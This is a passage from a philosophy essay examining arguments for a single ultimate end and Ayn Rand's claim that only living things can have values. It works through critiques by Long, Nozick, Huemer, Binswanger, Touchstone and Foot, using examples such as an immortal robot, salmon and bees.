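But Ruth may have no reason for her ranking. If a friend asks why she puts the service before the ordinary dinner, she can say that she just prefers it, and that preference is enough for her to act. The answer will not satisfy her if she wonders whether she is right to prefer it. She will then probably start to think about how she wants her life as a whole to go, and Long bases his argument for a single end on this kind of reflection.

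### Long's case for a single end

In a lecture, *The Praxeological Case for an Ultimate End*, Long holds that there has to be some final end. He argues for this more fully in a 2002 address, *Why Does Justice Have Good Consequences?*, using justice as his example. If justice were someone's only ultimate end, it would leave most of that person's life undecided. If it is one of several ultimate ends, the person has to fit them together, either by trading them off when they conflict or by understanding them in a way that prevents conflict. Either way, Long says, the person is asking how justice fits into "the broader goal of an integrated lifeplan", which the Greeks called *eudaimonia*, or living well. Justice then serves this more inclusive end and is not ultimate. The same reasoning would apply to Ruth's music, family and faith.

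This seems to turn the things she loves into tools. In *Reason and Value* (2000), Long answers by distinguishing two kinds of means. If a man wants to be well dressed, buying a necktie is an instrumental means, because it helps bring about his end but is separate from it. Wearing the tie is a constitutive means, because it is part of being well dressed. In the 2002 address, Long tests for the difference by asking whether someone could sensibly wish for the end without the means. A man can sensibly wish to be famous without having to write speeches, but not to play the *Moonlight Sonata* without playing its notes, because playing those notes in that order is playing the sonata. In Long's view, Ruth's three ends are constitutive means to her good life, as the notes are to the sonata.

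If this argument is right, Mises was wrong to think that reason cannot judge ultimate ends. He agreed that reason can judge means. The argument is that he mistook music and family for ultimate ends because he overlooked constitutive means, and that reason can therefore judge music and family too.

Constitutive means come in more than one form, which affects how far reason can guide the choice among them. In his 2003 review of Leland Yeager's *Ethics as Social Science*, Long adds that a means can be a way of making an end specific, as when he wears his Mises Institute tie because he wants to wear a tie. Similarly, the philosopher David Schmidtz describes in *Choosing Ends* someone who runs two miles to get aerobic exercise. The run is the exercise, but a stationary bicycle would have done as well, and the runner may choose whichever is easier on the knees. Nobody can replace the notes of the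 sonata in this way. If Ruth's cello playing is like the run, "living well" gives her a reason to do something of that general sort and leaves the choice to her.

*Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (2010), a reply to Long in The Objective Standard that defends Rand, rejects any firm line between the two kinds of means. It accuses Long of assuming that a means to an end cannot be part of that end. This is a misreading, since wearing the tie is a means that is part of the end. He also doesn't have to deny that one activity can be a means in both ways. Dinner with her daughter, for example, keeps Ruth fed and is also part of the life she wants.

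A more serious difficulty is that some of Ruth's concerns reach beyond her own life. Suppose she buys life insurance so that her daughter will have money after Ruth dies. The money cannot improve Ruth's life, because she will be dead when the insurer pays out. Long could say that having provided for her daughter is part of having lived well. This is plausible, but the reason seems to be that the daughter matters to Ruth in her own right. The good life does not explain Ruth's concern for her daughter in the way that the sonata explains the pianist's concern for a particular chord.

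The step from settling conflicts to having a life plan is also doubtful. To choose between a rehearsal and a dinner, Ruth has to compare two evenings, and people often settle such questions by mood or by taking turns. Long might answer that even a careless choice expresses some view of how best to live. But it would follow only that each choice has some such view behind it. Inferring that a single view lies behind all of them repeats the slip from "some" to "one" at a higher level. Ruth may put family first in December and music first in May without any opinion that covers both.

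Regret would support Long's view better. At sixty, Ruth may think that she gave too much of her life to music, although she played well, saw her daughter often and kept her faith. She did not fail at any of these three ends, but she seems to have failed at combining them, which suggests that she was trying to combine them well, as many thoughtful people do. But she may simply now rank the uses of her evenings differently. If she does care about balance, it is one more thing she wants rather than something every action requires, since people who never think about balance still act.

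Schmidtz gives a further reason to doubt that we need a single end. He argues that people can adopt ultimate ends rationally without one, because a person can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. In his example, a teenager named Kate decides to become a surgeon because she wants to settle on a career, but she may come to practise surgery for its own sake. Once she has a career, she no longer has to pursue the goal of finding one, but her devotion to surgery continues. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. Kate's choice was therefore rational even though surgery does not permanently serve a higher end. Schmidtz adds that ends we never chose, such as survival and being good at what we do, give us a fairly stable background for judging new ones.

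### Two denials that values need an ultimate value

Some writers on Rand reject her inference from the regress. According to Touchstone (2018), in *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, J. Charles King argued in 1986 that a system of values does not need an ultimate value or end. Ruth's life fits his claim if "ultimate" means a single end that governs the others. King also observed that someone who chooses to live in order to pursue other values treats life as an instrumental value. Ruth has to be alive to play, see her daughter and pray, but it does not follow that she does these things in order to stay alive.

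Touchstone replies that choosing to live from one moment to the next, for the sake of other values, eventually adds up to choosing one's life as a whole. She acknowledges, however, that people who decide moment by moment choose differently from people who have their whole lives in view. A simpler objection is that someone can keep choosing a means without it becoming her ultimate value, as when Ruth buys petrol every week for thirty years to visit her daughter.

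Touchstone also argues, with some later qualification, that life can be an ultimate value only because it ends. She thinks that if a being could live for ever, its means might really go on without limit toward no ultimate end. This confuses a series of actions over time with a series of reasons. If Ruth were immortal, she would have endless evenings, but she could still play the cello for its own sake on each of them. Aristotle's regress is a series of reasons, which can be short in a life of any length.

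Robert Hartford's "Ultimate Value: Self-Contradictory" (*The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies*, vol. 17, 2017) objects to the phrase "ultimate value." Rand defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep. Hartford would add that it must be a means to a further end, and under that definition nothing can be both a value and ultimate. According to Touchstone, he concludes that the last item in a series of values is an ultimate goal, not an ultimate value.

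Hartford accepts that the series has a last item, but the dispute is not only about words. His definition makes clear, as Rand's wording does not, that the earlier items are valuable because they serve the last one, which cannot be valuable in that sense. If all value consists in serving a goal, the final goal is just something the person pursues. Touchstone replies that the ultimate value is an integrated whole, not the last item in a chain. This makes it much like Long's inclusive end and raises the same question of whether people who act must have such a whole in view.

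### Hobbes, uneasiness and keeping things going

In his lecture on the ultimate end, Long reports that the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that there could be such an end in this life. Hobbes argued that someone who had reached an ultimate end such as happiness would have nothing left to do, and that since we are always doing something, we have never reached it.

Mises's claim that all action aims to relieve some felt uneasiness leads to a similar picture, in which a fully contented person would do nothing. Rand wrote "Nirvana-worship" beside it in her copy of *Human Action*. Even if every action aims to relieve uneasiness, it doesn't follow that all actions share one end, because each may relieve a different uneasiness. Ruth's unease at missing her daughter is different from her unease at playing badly, and relieving one may do nothing for the other.

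The claim is doubtful in any case. Long draws on the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that a person need not prefer the goal of an action to the present situation, only to what would happen without the action. Someone who leans on a door in a storm is content with the door closed and leans on it because it would otherwise blow open. Long adds that what we keep going may itself be an activity. A musician in the middle of a quartet may be exactly where she wants to be, and she plays on because the music would otherwise stop. Long says that Mises recognised this in some passages but in others wrote as if people must prefer their goal to the present situation.

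Rothbard thought that people are happiest when doing productive work, and he wanted to rid praxeology of the idea that only inactive rest could satisfy them. Mises had used the unpleasantness of labour to explain why people economise on it. Rothbard argued instead that they do so because working means giving up leisure, which is also worth having.

Nozick's point refutes Hobbes's argument, because a person can reach an ultimate end that consists in doing something and still have plenty to do. Long adds in the lecture that happiness has a threshold, and that someone who has passed it can become happier still. These points show only that an ultimate end is possible. The argument from conflicts would still have to show that everyone who acts has one, and that it stays the same throughout a person's life.

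### From living to valuing

Sheldon Richman, a libertarian writer, relies on Long in a short argument that tries to go all the way from life to value. In *The "Ought" World* (2025) he offers this chain:

1. To live is to act, because life is conditional.
2. To act is to choose.
3. To choose is to prefer.
4. To prefer is to value, or to pursue values.
5. To think is to act.
6. Therefore, to think is to value.

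He concludes that we are always in the world of "ought", whether we like it or not, and that Hume was wrong.

The claim that to live is to act is false if "action" means purposeful behaviour, since a patient in a coma is alive but does nothing on purpose. Staying alive does depend on certain things being done, but a nurse may do them. Richman can still reach his conclusion from the other four premises.

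Acting implies choosing on Mises's account, where even idleness can be a choice. Choosing almost always implies preferring, but a shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup has chosen it without preferring it to the other, although she did prefer having soup. The claim that to think is to act holds for working out a sum but not for a tune that runs through someone's head.

Most of the difficulty lies in the step from preferring to valuing. If valuing something means acting to get it, the step holds, and the conclusion is that anyone who thinks on purpose is trying to get something. But Richman adds that we can mistakenly think something good when it is bad. Valuing now includes judging the thing good, and someone can prefer a thing without judging it good, as O'Neil's burglar does when he prefers to steal but agrees that stealing is wrong.

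Even if we grant that Ruth judges the concert good, that does not give us an "ought". Her judgment is a fact about her, and a poisoner may judge his poison good too. Hume never denied that people have values, so Richman has not refuted him.

Richman also argues, because of the regress, that all action aims at one ultimate end, which he is willing to call the good, happiness or contentment. He asks in passing how a person could otherwise resolve conflicts between lesser ends, though Ruth resolved hers by ranking five evenings. He then quotes Long's summary of Aristotle, for whom the ultimate end is "implicit in every desire and every choice". On this view, no one can escape the end, whereas Rand made it depend on a choice to live. Richman welcomes this because it means no choice comes before morality. But he then faces O'Neil's reply to Rasmussen, that an end served by all choices alike gives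 no basis for choosing among them. To answer it, Richman has to say what the end consists of.

### How much "the best life" says

In *An Aristotelian Ethics of Virtue*, a later lecture in the same series, Long says that everyone has an ultimate end, then asks as a separate question what its content should be.

If Long is right, everyone who acts aims at the best life, including Croesus and the Buddhist monk. Ruth puts her daughter's birthday before the rehearsal, while another cellist in her position would miss his own daughter's birthday to practise. Each would be acting on a view of the best life, and the idea of a best life alone doesn't favour either view.

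The idea does rule out a few things. Long says in the first of these lectures that we are committed to overarching goals that are neither impossible nor too easy. In his review of Yeager, he says that reason can test ultimate ends for coherence, both internally and with one another. A man who wants to be a devoted father and also to spend eleven months of the year at sea therefore has a reason to change something, but the test does not determine which aim he should give up. A gangster who is loyal to his friends, generous to his children and careful with his money may have no conflict among his ends.

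A defender of the argument can try to define the best life more precisely. If "the best life" means whatever arrangement of ends a person prefers on the whole, everybody aims at it, but nobody can be wrong about what it contains. If it means a life of a certain kind, such as one that includes justice or the use of reason, people can be wrong about it, but the gangster may not be aiming at it. To hold that everybody aims at the best life and that people can be wrong about it, the defender has to show that the gangster really wants a life of that kind and has mistaken what it requires. Rand tried to use biology to establish what the best life consists of, arguing that the ultimate end of any living thing is its own life.

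## Rand's argument that only living things can have values

Rand made this argument most fully in "The Objectivist Ethics", a paper she read at the University of Wisconsin in February 1961. She complained that moralists had asked which values people should accept without first asking why people need values at all. Her answer was that human beings, like all other organisms, must act to stay alive, and that nothing could be good or bad for anyone if they did not have to.

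### The steps of the argument

Rand (1961) does not number her premises, and she takes some of them from a speech in her novel *Atlas Shrugged*. In order, they are roughly these:

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". | Definition |
| 2 | So something can be a value only to someone who acts for it and faces an alternative. | The definition, plus a premise that action requires an alternative |
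| 3 | The alternative behind all others is existence or non-existence. | A further premise |
| 4 | Only living things face that alternative, since they die if they stop acting, whereas matter only changes its form. | Alleged fact about organisms |
| 5 | So only living things can have values. | Steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Everything an organism's body does is directed at keeping it alive. | Alleged fact about organisms |
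| 7 | Lesser goals require an ultimate goal. | The regress argument |
| 8 | So an organism's own life is its ultimate value, and what furthers its life is good. | Steps 1, 6 and 7, plus a premise linking what an organism pursues to what is good for it |
| 9 | So what an organism is determines what it ought to do. | Step 8, plus a premise that it ought to do what is good for it |

The premise about alternatives in step 2 is plausible. Nobody tries to make two and two equal four, because they equal four whatever anyone does.

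The last two steps need more support. Under the definition in step 1, cigarettes are a value to a smoker, because he acts to get them. Under step 8 they are bad for him, because they threaten his life. Rand accepts both results, since she thinks people often pursue what harms them. But she needs a reason to move from what an organism pursues to what is good for it, and her definition does not provide one.

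The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this objection in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* by distinguishing two meanings of "value". Calling equality one of John's values can mean that John believes it is good, while calling it a value can mean that it is good. If Rand uses the word in the first sense, she can show only that organisms value their lives. If she uses it in the second, her definition is false, because people act to get things that aren't good.

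Huemer's thirteen-step reconstruction of Rand's argument is close to the one above, but it spells out two premises that she leaves unstated. The first is that a living thing pursues only its own life as an end in itself. The second is that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. Huemer objects that the second premise is already ethical egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests, which Rand claimed to prove. Even if she had shown that each creature's life is the only thing good for it, an altruist could accept this and try to preserve everyone's life.

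He also objects that her question "of value to whom and for what?" presupposes that all value is agent-relative, meaning that whatever is valuable is valuable to some particular individual. Someone who says it is good that intelligent life exists on Earth may mean that it is simply good, not good for anyone in particular. Rand's definition excludes this, since acting to gain something requires someone who acts. But her definition shows only that her opponent uses the word "value" differently, not that he is wrong.

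Another of Huemer's objections is weaker. He supposes that he is certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow, whatever he does. The money would clearly still have value to him. But he states the premise he is attacking as the claim that something can be valuable to an entity only if the entity faces alternatives, and he would still face alternatives, since he could spend the money well or badly, or lose it. The example refutes only a stricter premise, that something can be valuable to us only if we might fail to get it.

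### Which things can cease to exist

Rand claims that only living things face the alternative of existence or non-existence, but it is not obvious why, since fire can destroy a house. Huemer considers five interpretations of the claim and rejects them all. If a burnt house has not gone out of existence because its matter survives, neither has a dead cat. If a thing's existence must depend on what it does, a computer can qualify, because Huemer may destroy his if it stops working. If a thing must take in material to go on existing, a cloud qualifies, because it has to take in water. If facing the alternative requires free will, plants and amoebas do not face it.

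Rasmussen (1980), in *A Groundwork for Rights*, had already answered part of this. He says that someone can rebuild a sofa as a bed or smash a boulder into gravel, but the sofa and the boulder do not face these possibilities as alternatives, because neither does anything to keep itself in existence.

This deals with the house, but a candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, without which it would go out. So a flame keeps itself in existence by its own activity, yet few people would say that wax is good for it in a sense that matters to ethics. A defender of Rand could say that an amoeba differs from a flame because natural selection shaped its workings, so that amoebas take in food as they do because this helped earlier amoebas. That is a real difference, but natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, so this defence makes survival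 look less like the only goal.

### The indestructible robot

Rand supports her claim with a thought experiment about an immortal, indestructible robot, "an entity which moves and acts, but which cannot be ...". She says it would have nothing to gain or lose, and so could have no interests, goals or values. She wants the reader to conclude that something that acts as we do but cannot die would have no values.

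Rand's robot is immortal, but Long observes that it also cannot be affected by anything, so it is unclear what Rand would say about a being that events can affect but not destroy. Suppose a cellist cannot die or fall ill, but wrong notes still annoy her and she misses her friends when they are away. In Long's terms, she could succeed or fail in living a life appropriate to her nature, even though she could not fail to survive. Perhaps nothing matters to Rand's robot only because nothing can affect it, and its immortality is irrelevant.

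Rasmussen's paper contains an argument that would close this gap. He says that behaviour can aim at an end only if three conditions hold:

1. There is an alternative, so that the end may or may not come about.
2. The outcome depends on what the agent does.
3. The outcome makes a difference to the agent.

He then argues that the most basic difference anything can make to an agent is whether the agent exists. If no action could affect that, no other difference would be possible.

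The immortal cellist meets all three conditions when she practises a difficult passage. She may or may not master it, the outcome depends on her, and she will be pleased or disappointed by it. Rasmussen is right that she has to exist in order to be disappointed. But an immortal being always meets that requirement, so it doesn't follow that she has to be able to stop existing.

Touchstone (2015), in *Rand and the Austrians*, collects several similar points from other writers. David Brown asked why a robot without physical needs could not have artistic or intellectual pursuits. J. Charles King asked whether the robot has desires, since the example is uninteresting if it has none. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's student and heir, replied on Rand's behalf that living things "pursue values in order to exist", and that a robot would not need recreation because it would have nothing to rest from. Touchstone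 answers by citing the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who reports that psychologists regard boredom as a motive in its own right. A robot that shared this motive could take up music just to avoid boredom. It could also aim to play a piece without mistakes, if it could make mistakes and cared about them. Touchstone accepts Rand's view that life is the ultimate value for human beings, but she does not think that only mortal beings can have values.

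### Nozick's machine and real robots

Robert Nozick went further in his 1971 article "On the Randian Argument" in *The Personalist*. According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a post defending Rand, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. If so, a being can have values even though nothing is at stake for it. Ruth's life insurance, which pays out only after her death, is a human example.

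Nozick's example does not settle the matter, because Rand would deny that the machine values anything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) explains that critics think Rand's own example begs the question in the same way, by assuming that only living things can come to harm. The entry adds that real robots, unlike Rand's, break down, sometimes because they performed their own functions badly. It concludes that we can "quite straightforwardly" say that such robots have values.

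Defenders of Rand have replied that critics misunderstand the immortality she had in mind. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value*, which answers a question about life-extending technology, says that Rand meant a being that need not act to go on living. Someone with an indefinite lifespan still has to eat and avoid accidents. It also questions whether anything as organised as a living thing could be immortal in Rand's sense, since it would have to survive even in the heart of a star. This reply shows that better medicine would not turn people into Rand's robot, but it does not address an ordinary robot that has to reach sunlight before its batteries freeze.

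Rand could reply that the robot does have values. She defines life as "a process of self-sustaining and self-generated action", and a robot that looked after itself well enough might count as alive under this definition, whatever it was made of. But then a critic could not find a non-living thing with values, because any apparent example would count as alive. Step 5 would hold because of how Rand defines life, and it would tell us less about the world.

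### Goals and mere effects

Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and associate of Rand, answered Nozick in a long letter in 1977, which the Ayn Rand Society later published on its blog, Check Your Premises. Nozick told him by phone that he had put the letter on a large pile of papers and might never get to it.

Binswanger argues that we cannot distinguish an action's goal from its mere effects without referring to the agent's life. He imagines an indestructible robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. He asks why we should call the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect if neither result makes any difference to the robot. Binswanger compares the robot with the philosopher Carl Hempel's example of a beating heart, which circulates blood and also makes a noise. We say the heart's function is to circulate blood, partly because circulation keeps the animal alive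 and the noise does not.

The comparison works well for hearts, but we can identify the robot's goal in another way. A robot whose goal is to make piles will gather the stones again if someone scatters them, going around any obstacle, but will do nothing to replace the footprints if someone sweeps them away. This test does not depend on whether the piles benefit the robot.

Binswanger could reply that a thermostat passes the same test, since it corrects the temperature whenever a room cools, yet a warm room does not matter to it. This is a good reply, but it changes the question from whether the stone-gathering robot has a goal to whether it cares about reaching it. The robot has a goal in the sense that it adjusts its behaviour to reach a result, but it may not care about that result. So we need to know what caring requires, and whether it requires being mortal.

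Binswanger says that the robot feels no pleasure or pain, and that these are based on life. Rand described them as an automatic guardian of the organism's life. As evidence she cited children born unable to feel pain, who rarely survive long because they do not notice injuries. These cases show that pain helps us survive, but not that it matters only for that reason. Morphine is good for a woman who has a few hours to live and is in agony, even though it will not prolong her life.

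Nozick also asked why the robot could not read *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and start to pursue Objectivist values. Binswanger answers that one of the arguments it found convincing would be that it cannot have values. But a robot that could follow this argument could presumably also get it wrong. If it cared about getting it right, it would have a goal unrelated to staying alive, and his answer does not explain why it could not care.

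### Cancer and its cure

Even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is one of them. To get from the one claim to the other, Nozick suggested, Rand would need an argument like this:

1. Having values is itself valuable.
2. Whatever is necessary for something valuable is valuable too.
3. Life is necessary for having values.
4. Therefore life is valuable.

He then gave a counterexample to the reasoning. If nobody ever got cancer, nobody would value a cure for it. Getting cancer is therefore necessary for having this value, so by the same reasoning it is valuable. We could avoid this by counting something as valuable only if it is necessary for all values, since people would have other values in a world without cancer. But Rand says that an indestructible being could have no values, which makes being destructible necessary for all of them. She would then have to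 accept that being mortal is valuable. Because we act only to get or keep what we could lack, she would also have to accept that not yet having everything we want is valuable, and she wanted neither conclusion.

A precondition for valuing can therefore be good, bad or neither. Leland Yeager similarly remarked that life is a precondition for misery as well as for values.

Binswanger thinks Nozick misread the argument. On his reading, Rand claims that we cannot form the concept of value without the concept of life, so that "to be a value is to be pro-life". Anyone who speaks of values apart from life would be committing what Rand called the fallacy of the stolen concept, which is using a concept while denying another on which it depends. But even if the concept of value depends on the concept of life, it does not follow that everything we value has to serve life. We cannot understand what a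 widow is without understanding what marriage is, but it does not follow that widows have to serve the institution of marriage.

Many critics say that once people have done enough to stay alive, they can spend the rest of their time on things that do not help them live. Binswanger replies that there is no spare time, because everything we do uses time and energy, so whatever doesn't help us live works against our lives to some extent. But the same argument applies to any goal that takes time and effort. Ruth could say that each hour she spends on something other than the cello is lost to music, so everything she does is either for music or against it. Binswanger's reply shows that we can judge every action by its effect on life, but not that we have to, or that this is the most important way to judge it.

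According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Eric Mack objected that a person can regard survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment. The entry says Rand's answer is that any ultimate end other than survival would lead to death if someone pursued it consistently. This seems false of many ends. A nun may live to ninety, and regular meals and sleep help her to go on praying. Even if an end would lead to death, that counts decisively against it only for someone whose ultimate end is already life.

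Mack also proposed a more modest version of Rand's argument, which Touchstone describes. It assumes only that we need guidance to reach some worthwhile end, not that life is a value. Death cannot be that end, because we would reach it by doing nothing or by acting at random. Since life and death are the only basic alternatives, the end must be life. The argument has the advantage of explaining why anyone would need a code of values. But it works only if life and death are the only possible ends, and people also need guidance to play a sonata, raise children or find God.

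A person whose ultimate end is death can still need a good deal of guidance on how to act. Nozick suggested that someone might want the greatest possible amount of death, just as Rand wants life. Elliot Temple, in a comment printed with the Conjectures and Refutations post, points out that killing everything in the universe would require space travel, technology and a peaceful economy to pay for them. Temple takes this to favour Rand, because such a person would have to live by her principles for a very long time. But that person would pursue survival and productive work only as means to the ultimate end of death.

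### Whether death has to be certain

Touchstone tries to strengthen Rand's premises by claiming that life can be an ultimate value only because it ends. She argues that the mere possibility of death makes life a fundamental value, since we have to stay alive to pursue anything else. But for life to be the ultimate value, she argues, death has to be certain and we have to know that it is.

In her example, two beings run the same risk of dying early each year. One will die after ten years if nothing kills it sooner, while the other could live forever. She assumes that acting virtuously reduces the risk, and calculates how long each being can expect to live.

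| Yearly risk of early death | Expected years, if life ends at ten | Share of the ten years | Expected years, if life has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.19 | 42% | 5 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 61% | 10 |
| 1% | 9.47 | 95% | 100 |

(Touchstone borrows a formula that economists use to value future income. Taking a risk of 10% literally, and counting only completed years, gives about 5.9 years and 9 years in the second row. The pattern is the same.)

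Touchstone says that for the being with a limited life, ten years is a whole towards which it can direct its actions, and it can measure how much of that whole it is likely to get. For the other being, any expected life is a negligible fraction of eternity. She compares the limited life to a piece of music that a musician hopes to play to the end.

The numbers do not support her conclusion very well. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% gives the mortal being about three more years, but gives the potentially immortal being ninety. If either has more reason to be careful with its life, it is surely the potentially immortal one. The missing percentage means only that it cannot express its gain as a share of a total. A fixed limit also does not make a period an ultimate value. A prisoner knows the length of his sentence and can work out how much of it he is likely to serve, but that does not make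 serving it his highest goal.

Touchstone partly withdraws the claim, conceding that the potentially immortal being could compare its expected life with the longer one it would have if it took fewer risks, and that this may be enough to make life its ultimate value. Her argument is also narrower than Rand's. Animals do not know that they must die, so on Touchstone's view life cannot be their ultimate value in the way it is ours, whereas Rand said that life is the ultimate value of every living thing.

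### Salmon, bees and amoebas

In step 6, Rand claims that every function of every organism is directed to a single goal, maintaining its own life. She gives the amoeba's feeding and the circulation of human blood as examples. She adds that plants and animals cannot act for their own destruction.

Many organisms behave in ways that do not fit this account. Sockeye salmon stop feeding when they leave the sea to breed. They swim upriver on their reserves of fat and muscle, spawn, and die within weeks. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting in the skin, tears its own abdomen and dies. Most workers never have offspring, and spend their lives feeding and defending the queen's. A cow's udder does nothing to keep the cow alive. Even an amoeba, when it has eaten enough, divides in two, and it is hard to say that the original amoeba has preserved itself.

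Evolutionary biology explains these cases easily. Natural selection favours traits that spread the genes responsible for them, and survival matters to the extent that it helps spread those genes. A bee that dies defending its colony protects relatives that carry many of the same genes. Huemer therefore argues that if organisms had an ultimate value in this sense, it would be the reproduction of their genes. He does not think they have one, because he holds that only creatures with intentions have purposes in nature.

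Rand says in a note that she does not mean that plants and simple animals have purposes. Huemer takes her to mean only that their actions result in staying alive. But those actions have many other results, including body heat and offspring. He adds that a rock rolling downhill gains kinetic energy, which would be a value to the rock if being a result were enough to make something a value.

Binswanger's account of functions gives Rand a good answer about the rock, since kinetic energy does not benefit the rock. It is less helpful with the bee, because by his test a result is an agent's goal when it benefits the agent's life, and a bee that stings a bear does not benefit from doing so. He would have to say either that defence is not the function of the sting, which no biologist would accept, or that a function may benefit others. If it may benefit others, then an agent can have goals that do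 not serve its own life, which he denied in the case of the robot.

The test also cannot support step 6. If we count an effect as an organism's goal only when it helps the organism survive, then all its goals will help it survive by definition, whatever we discover about salmon or bees. Rand presents the step as something we learn by observing organisms, but under this test no observation could show it to be false.

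Check Your Premises reports that Binswanger later developed his theory in a book, *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990), and in a 1992 article in *The Monist*.

A defender could instead reply that "life" includes the whole life cycle, so spawning is part of a salmon's life even though it kills the salmon. This fits the biology much better. But Rand says the basic alternative is existence or non-existence, and a salmon that did not spawn might exist longer. If a salmon's life includes the act that ends it, furthering that life cannot simply mean helping the salmon go on existing.

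George Felis's 2009 dissertation, *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, uses an argument of the same type as Rand's to reach a very different ethics. Felis looks to biology for what is valuable to an organism and identifies it with what benefits the organism's evolutionary fitness. Since natural selection can favour helping relatives, and cultural selection can extend concern further, he concludes that what is of value to a human being includes every other human being, at least in a certain respect. Few people would accept evolutionary fitness as a guide to their own lives. A man who wanted to maximise his fitness might donate to many sperm banks, but we would not think that this made his life go well. But anyone who rejects Felis's standard because nobody needs to care about what evolution favours has to explain why a similar objection does not apply to Rand's.

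### Foot's natural goodness

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who was not an Objectivist, also based judgments of good and bad on the nature of living things. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argues that we evaluate a plant or animal by how members of its species live. Owls hunt at night, so an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Honeybees dance to tell one another where nectar is, so a bee that finds nectar and does not dance is defective, although its failure to dance may do it no harm.

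For plants and animals, Foot thinks these judgments depend on what a species needs for survival and reproduction. On her account, a sockeye salmon that stayed in the sea would therefore be defective even if it lived longer than the others. By the same standard, a worker bee that will not sting an intruder is a bad worker bee.

This makes Foot's account better biology than Rand's, but it cannot support the ethics Rand wanted, in which each person's own life comes first. Rand began by asking to whom something is a value, whereas on Foot's view, being a good member of a species can be bad for the individual, as it is for the bee that stings. If a wolf's goodness includes helping the pack, human goodness may include helping other people, whether or not this benefits the helper.

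Foot does not apply the standard for animals directly to people. She says infertility is a defect in a human being, but choosing to have no children need not be, because human good is not the same as the good of a plant or animal. This is sensible, but it means that facts about survival and reproduction do not determine how people should live. We need a further account of what makes a human life good, and people disagree about that much more than about what makes an owl's life good. O'Neil's burglar could also accept that he is a defective specimen and ask why that should bother him.

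### From what a thing is to what it ought to do

Rand ends this part of her paper with a short answer to Hume: "The fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do." Some facts about plants support this. A plant grows towards the light and takes in water, and Rand says that it cannot do anything except further its life. But if so, it cannot disobey, and O'Neil observed that "ought" is out of place where nobody can disobey. When we say that a plant ought to have more sun, we mean that it needs more sun or that its owner should move it.

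"Ought" can apply to people because they can disobey. But Rand insists that human beings have no "automatic code of survival" and no automatic values. They have to discover what keeps them alive, and they can choose to ignore it. Some aim at their own destruction. Life is a plant's ultimate value because everything the plant does is directed at staying alive, and this is not true of people. If the argument for step 8 depends on what an organism actually pursues, it does not establish that life is the ultimate value of a person who is not trying to stay alive. Rand's own solution is that people have to choose to live, which makes her "ought" conditional on that choice.

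In a 1978 reply to Nozick in *The Personalist*, the philosophers Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen try to specify how a thing's nature determines what is good for it. According to Staff of Ra's critical blog post *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), their premises are that life is an ultimate end for any living thing and that nothing can be alive without being a particular kind of living thing. They conclude that the ultimate value of each living thing is life as the kind of thing it is. Since a human being is a rational animal, its ultimate value is life as a rational animal.

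The post objects with a parody. Everyone must exist in some particular place, but it does not follow that a person's location determines whether their life is a success. The parody is not entirely fair, since an organism's kind affects what it needs far more than its location does. Trout, unlike cats, need to live in water. But this supports only the claim that different kinds of organism need different means to stay alive. Den Uyl and Rasmussen make the stronger claim that living in the manner of one's kind is itself the end. Their first premise is plausible, if at all, because organisms struggle to stay alive. The post argues that "life" means continued existence in that premise but living well in their conclusion.

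## Survival or flourishing as the standard of value

Rand's standard of value has the same ambiguity that the blog post found in Den Uyl and Rasmussen. Her standard is "man's survival qua man", where "qua" means "as". In a passage from her 1961 paper that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she explains this as "the terms, methods, conditions and goals required for the survival of a rational being" over a whole lifetime, so far as these are open to choice. Methods and conditions sound like things a person needs to stay alive, but goals are usually what a person stays alive for. So Rand may have meant survival in the ordinary sense, or flourishing, which is living well as the kind of being one is.

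### Standard and purpose

Rand distinguishes a standard from a purpose. A standard is an abstract principle for measuring choices, and hers, "man's survival qua man", is the same for everyone. A purpose is something particular that a person tries to achieve, and each person's purpose is his or her own life. A cellist with a daughter, for example, aims at a life that includes her music and her daughter rather than at human life in general, and the standard is supposed to help her judge what serves that life.

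Salmieri (2026), in *“Man’s Life” as the Standard of Value*, a defence of Rand's ethics, compares living by her standard to writing a sonnet for a friend's wedding. Every poet follows the same rules, but the rules do not supply a theme, and two equally good sonnets could have nothing else in common. Similarly, Rand thinks people with very different careers and friends can all meet her standard perfectly.

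The distinction explains how one standard can fit many lives, but not what the standard measures. Long points out that the standard may be either a set of generalisations about how to stay alive, which we use because working out every case separately is too hard, or an ideal of human life that each person's life has to meet.

### Two readings of "survival qua man"

Suppose two men both live to eighty-five. One is a doctor, and the other lives comfortably on money he has swindled from investors, who never find out.

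On the survival reading, the goal is to stay alive, and "qua man" limits only the means. Human beings cannot live on grass or by instinct, so we have to look to human nature to learn what keeps them alive. The swindler took more risks than the doctor, but he stayed alive just as well.

On the flourishing reading, "qua man" describes the goal itself. Some ways of living are properly human and others are not, so the swindler has failed even though he lived as long as the doctor. In Long's terms, honesty is an instrumental means to survival but a constitutive means to flourishing, because living honestly is part of flourishing.

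Rand's essays mostly favour the survival reading. Her claim that an indestructible robot could have no values makes more sense if the goal is to stay alive, since a robot that cannot die might still live well or badly. In Cato Unbound, Huemer cites her later essay "Causality Versus Duty", where she says "life or death is man's only fundamental alternative". He takes "life" there to mean simply not dying.

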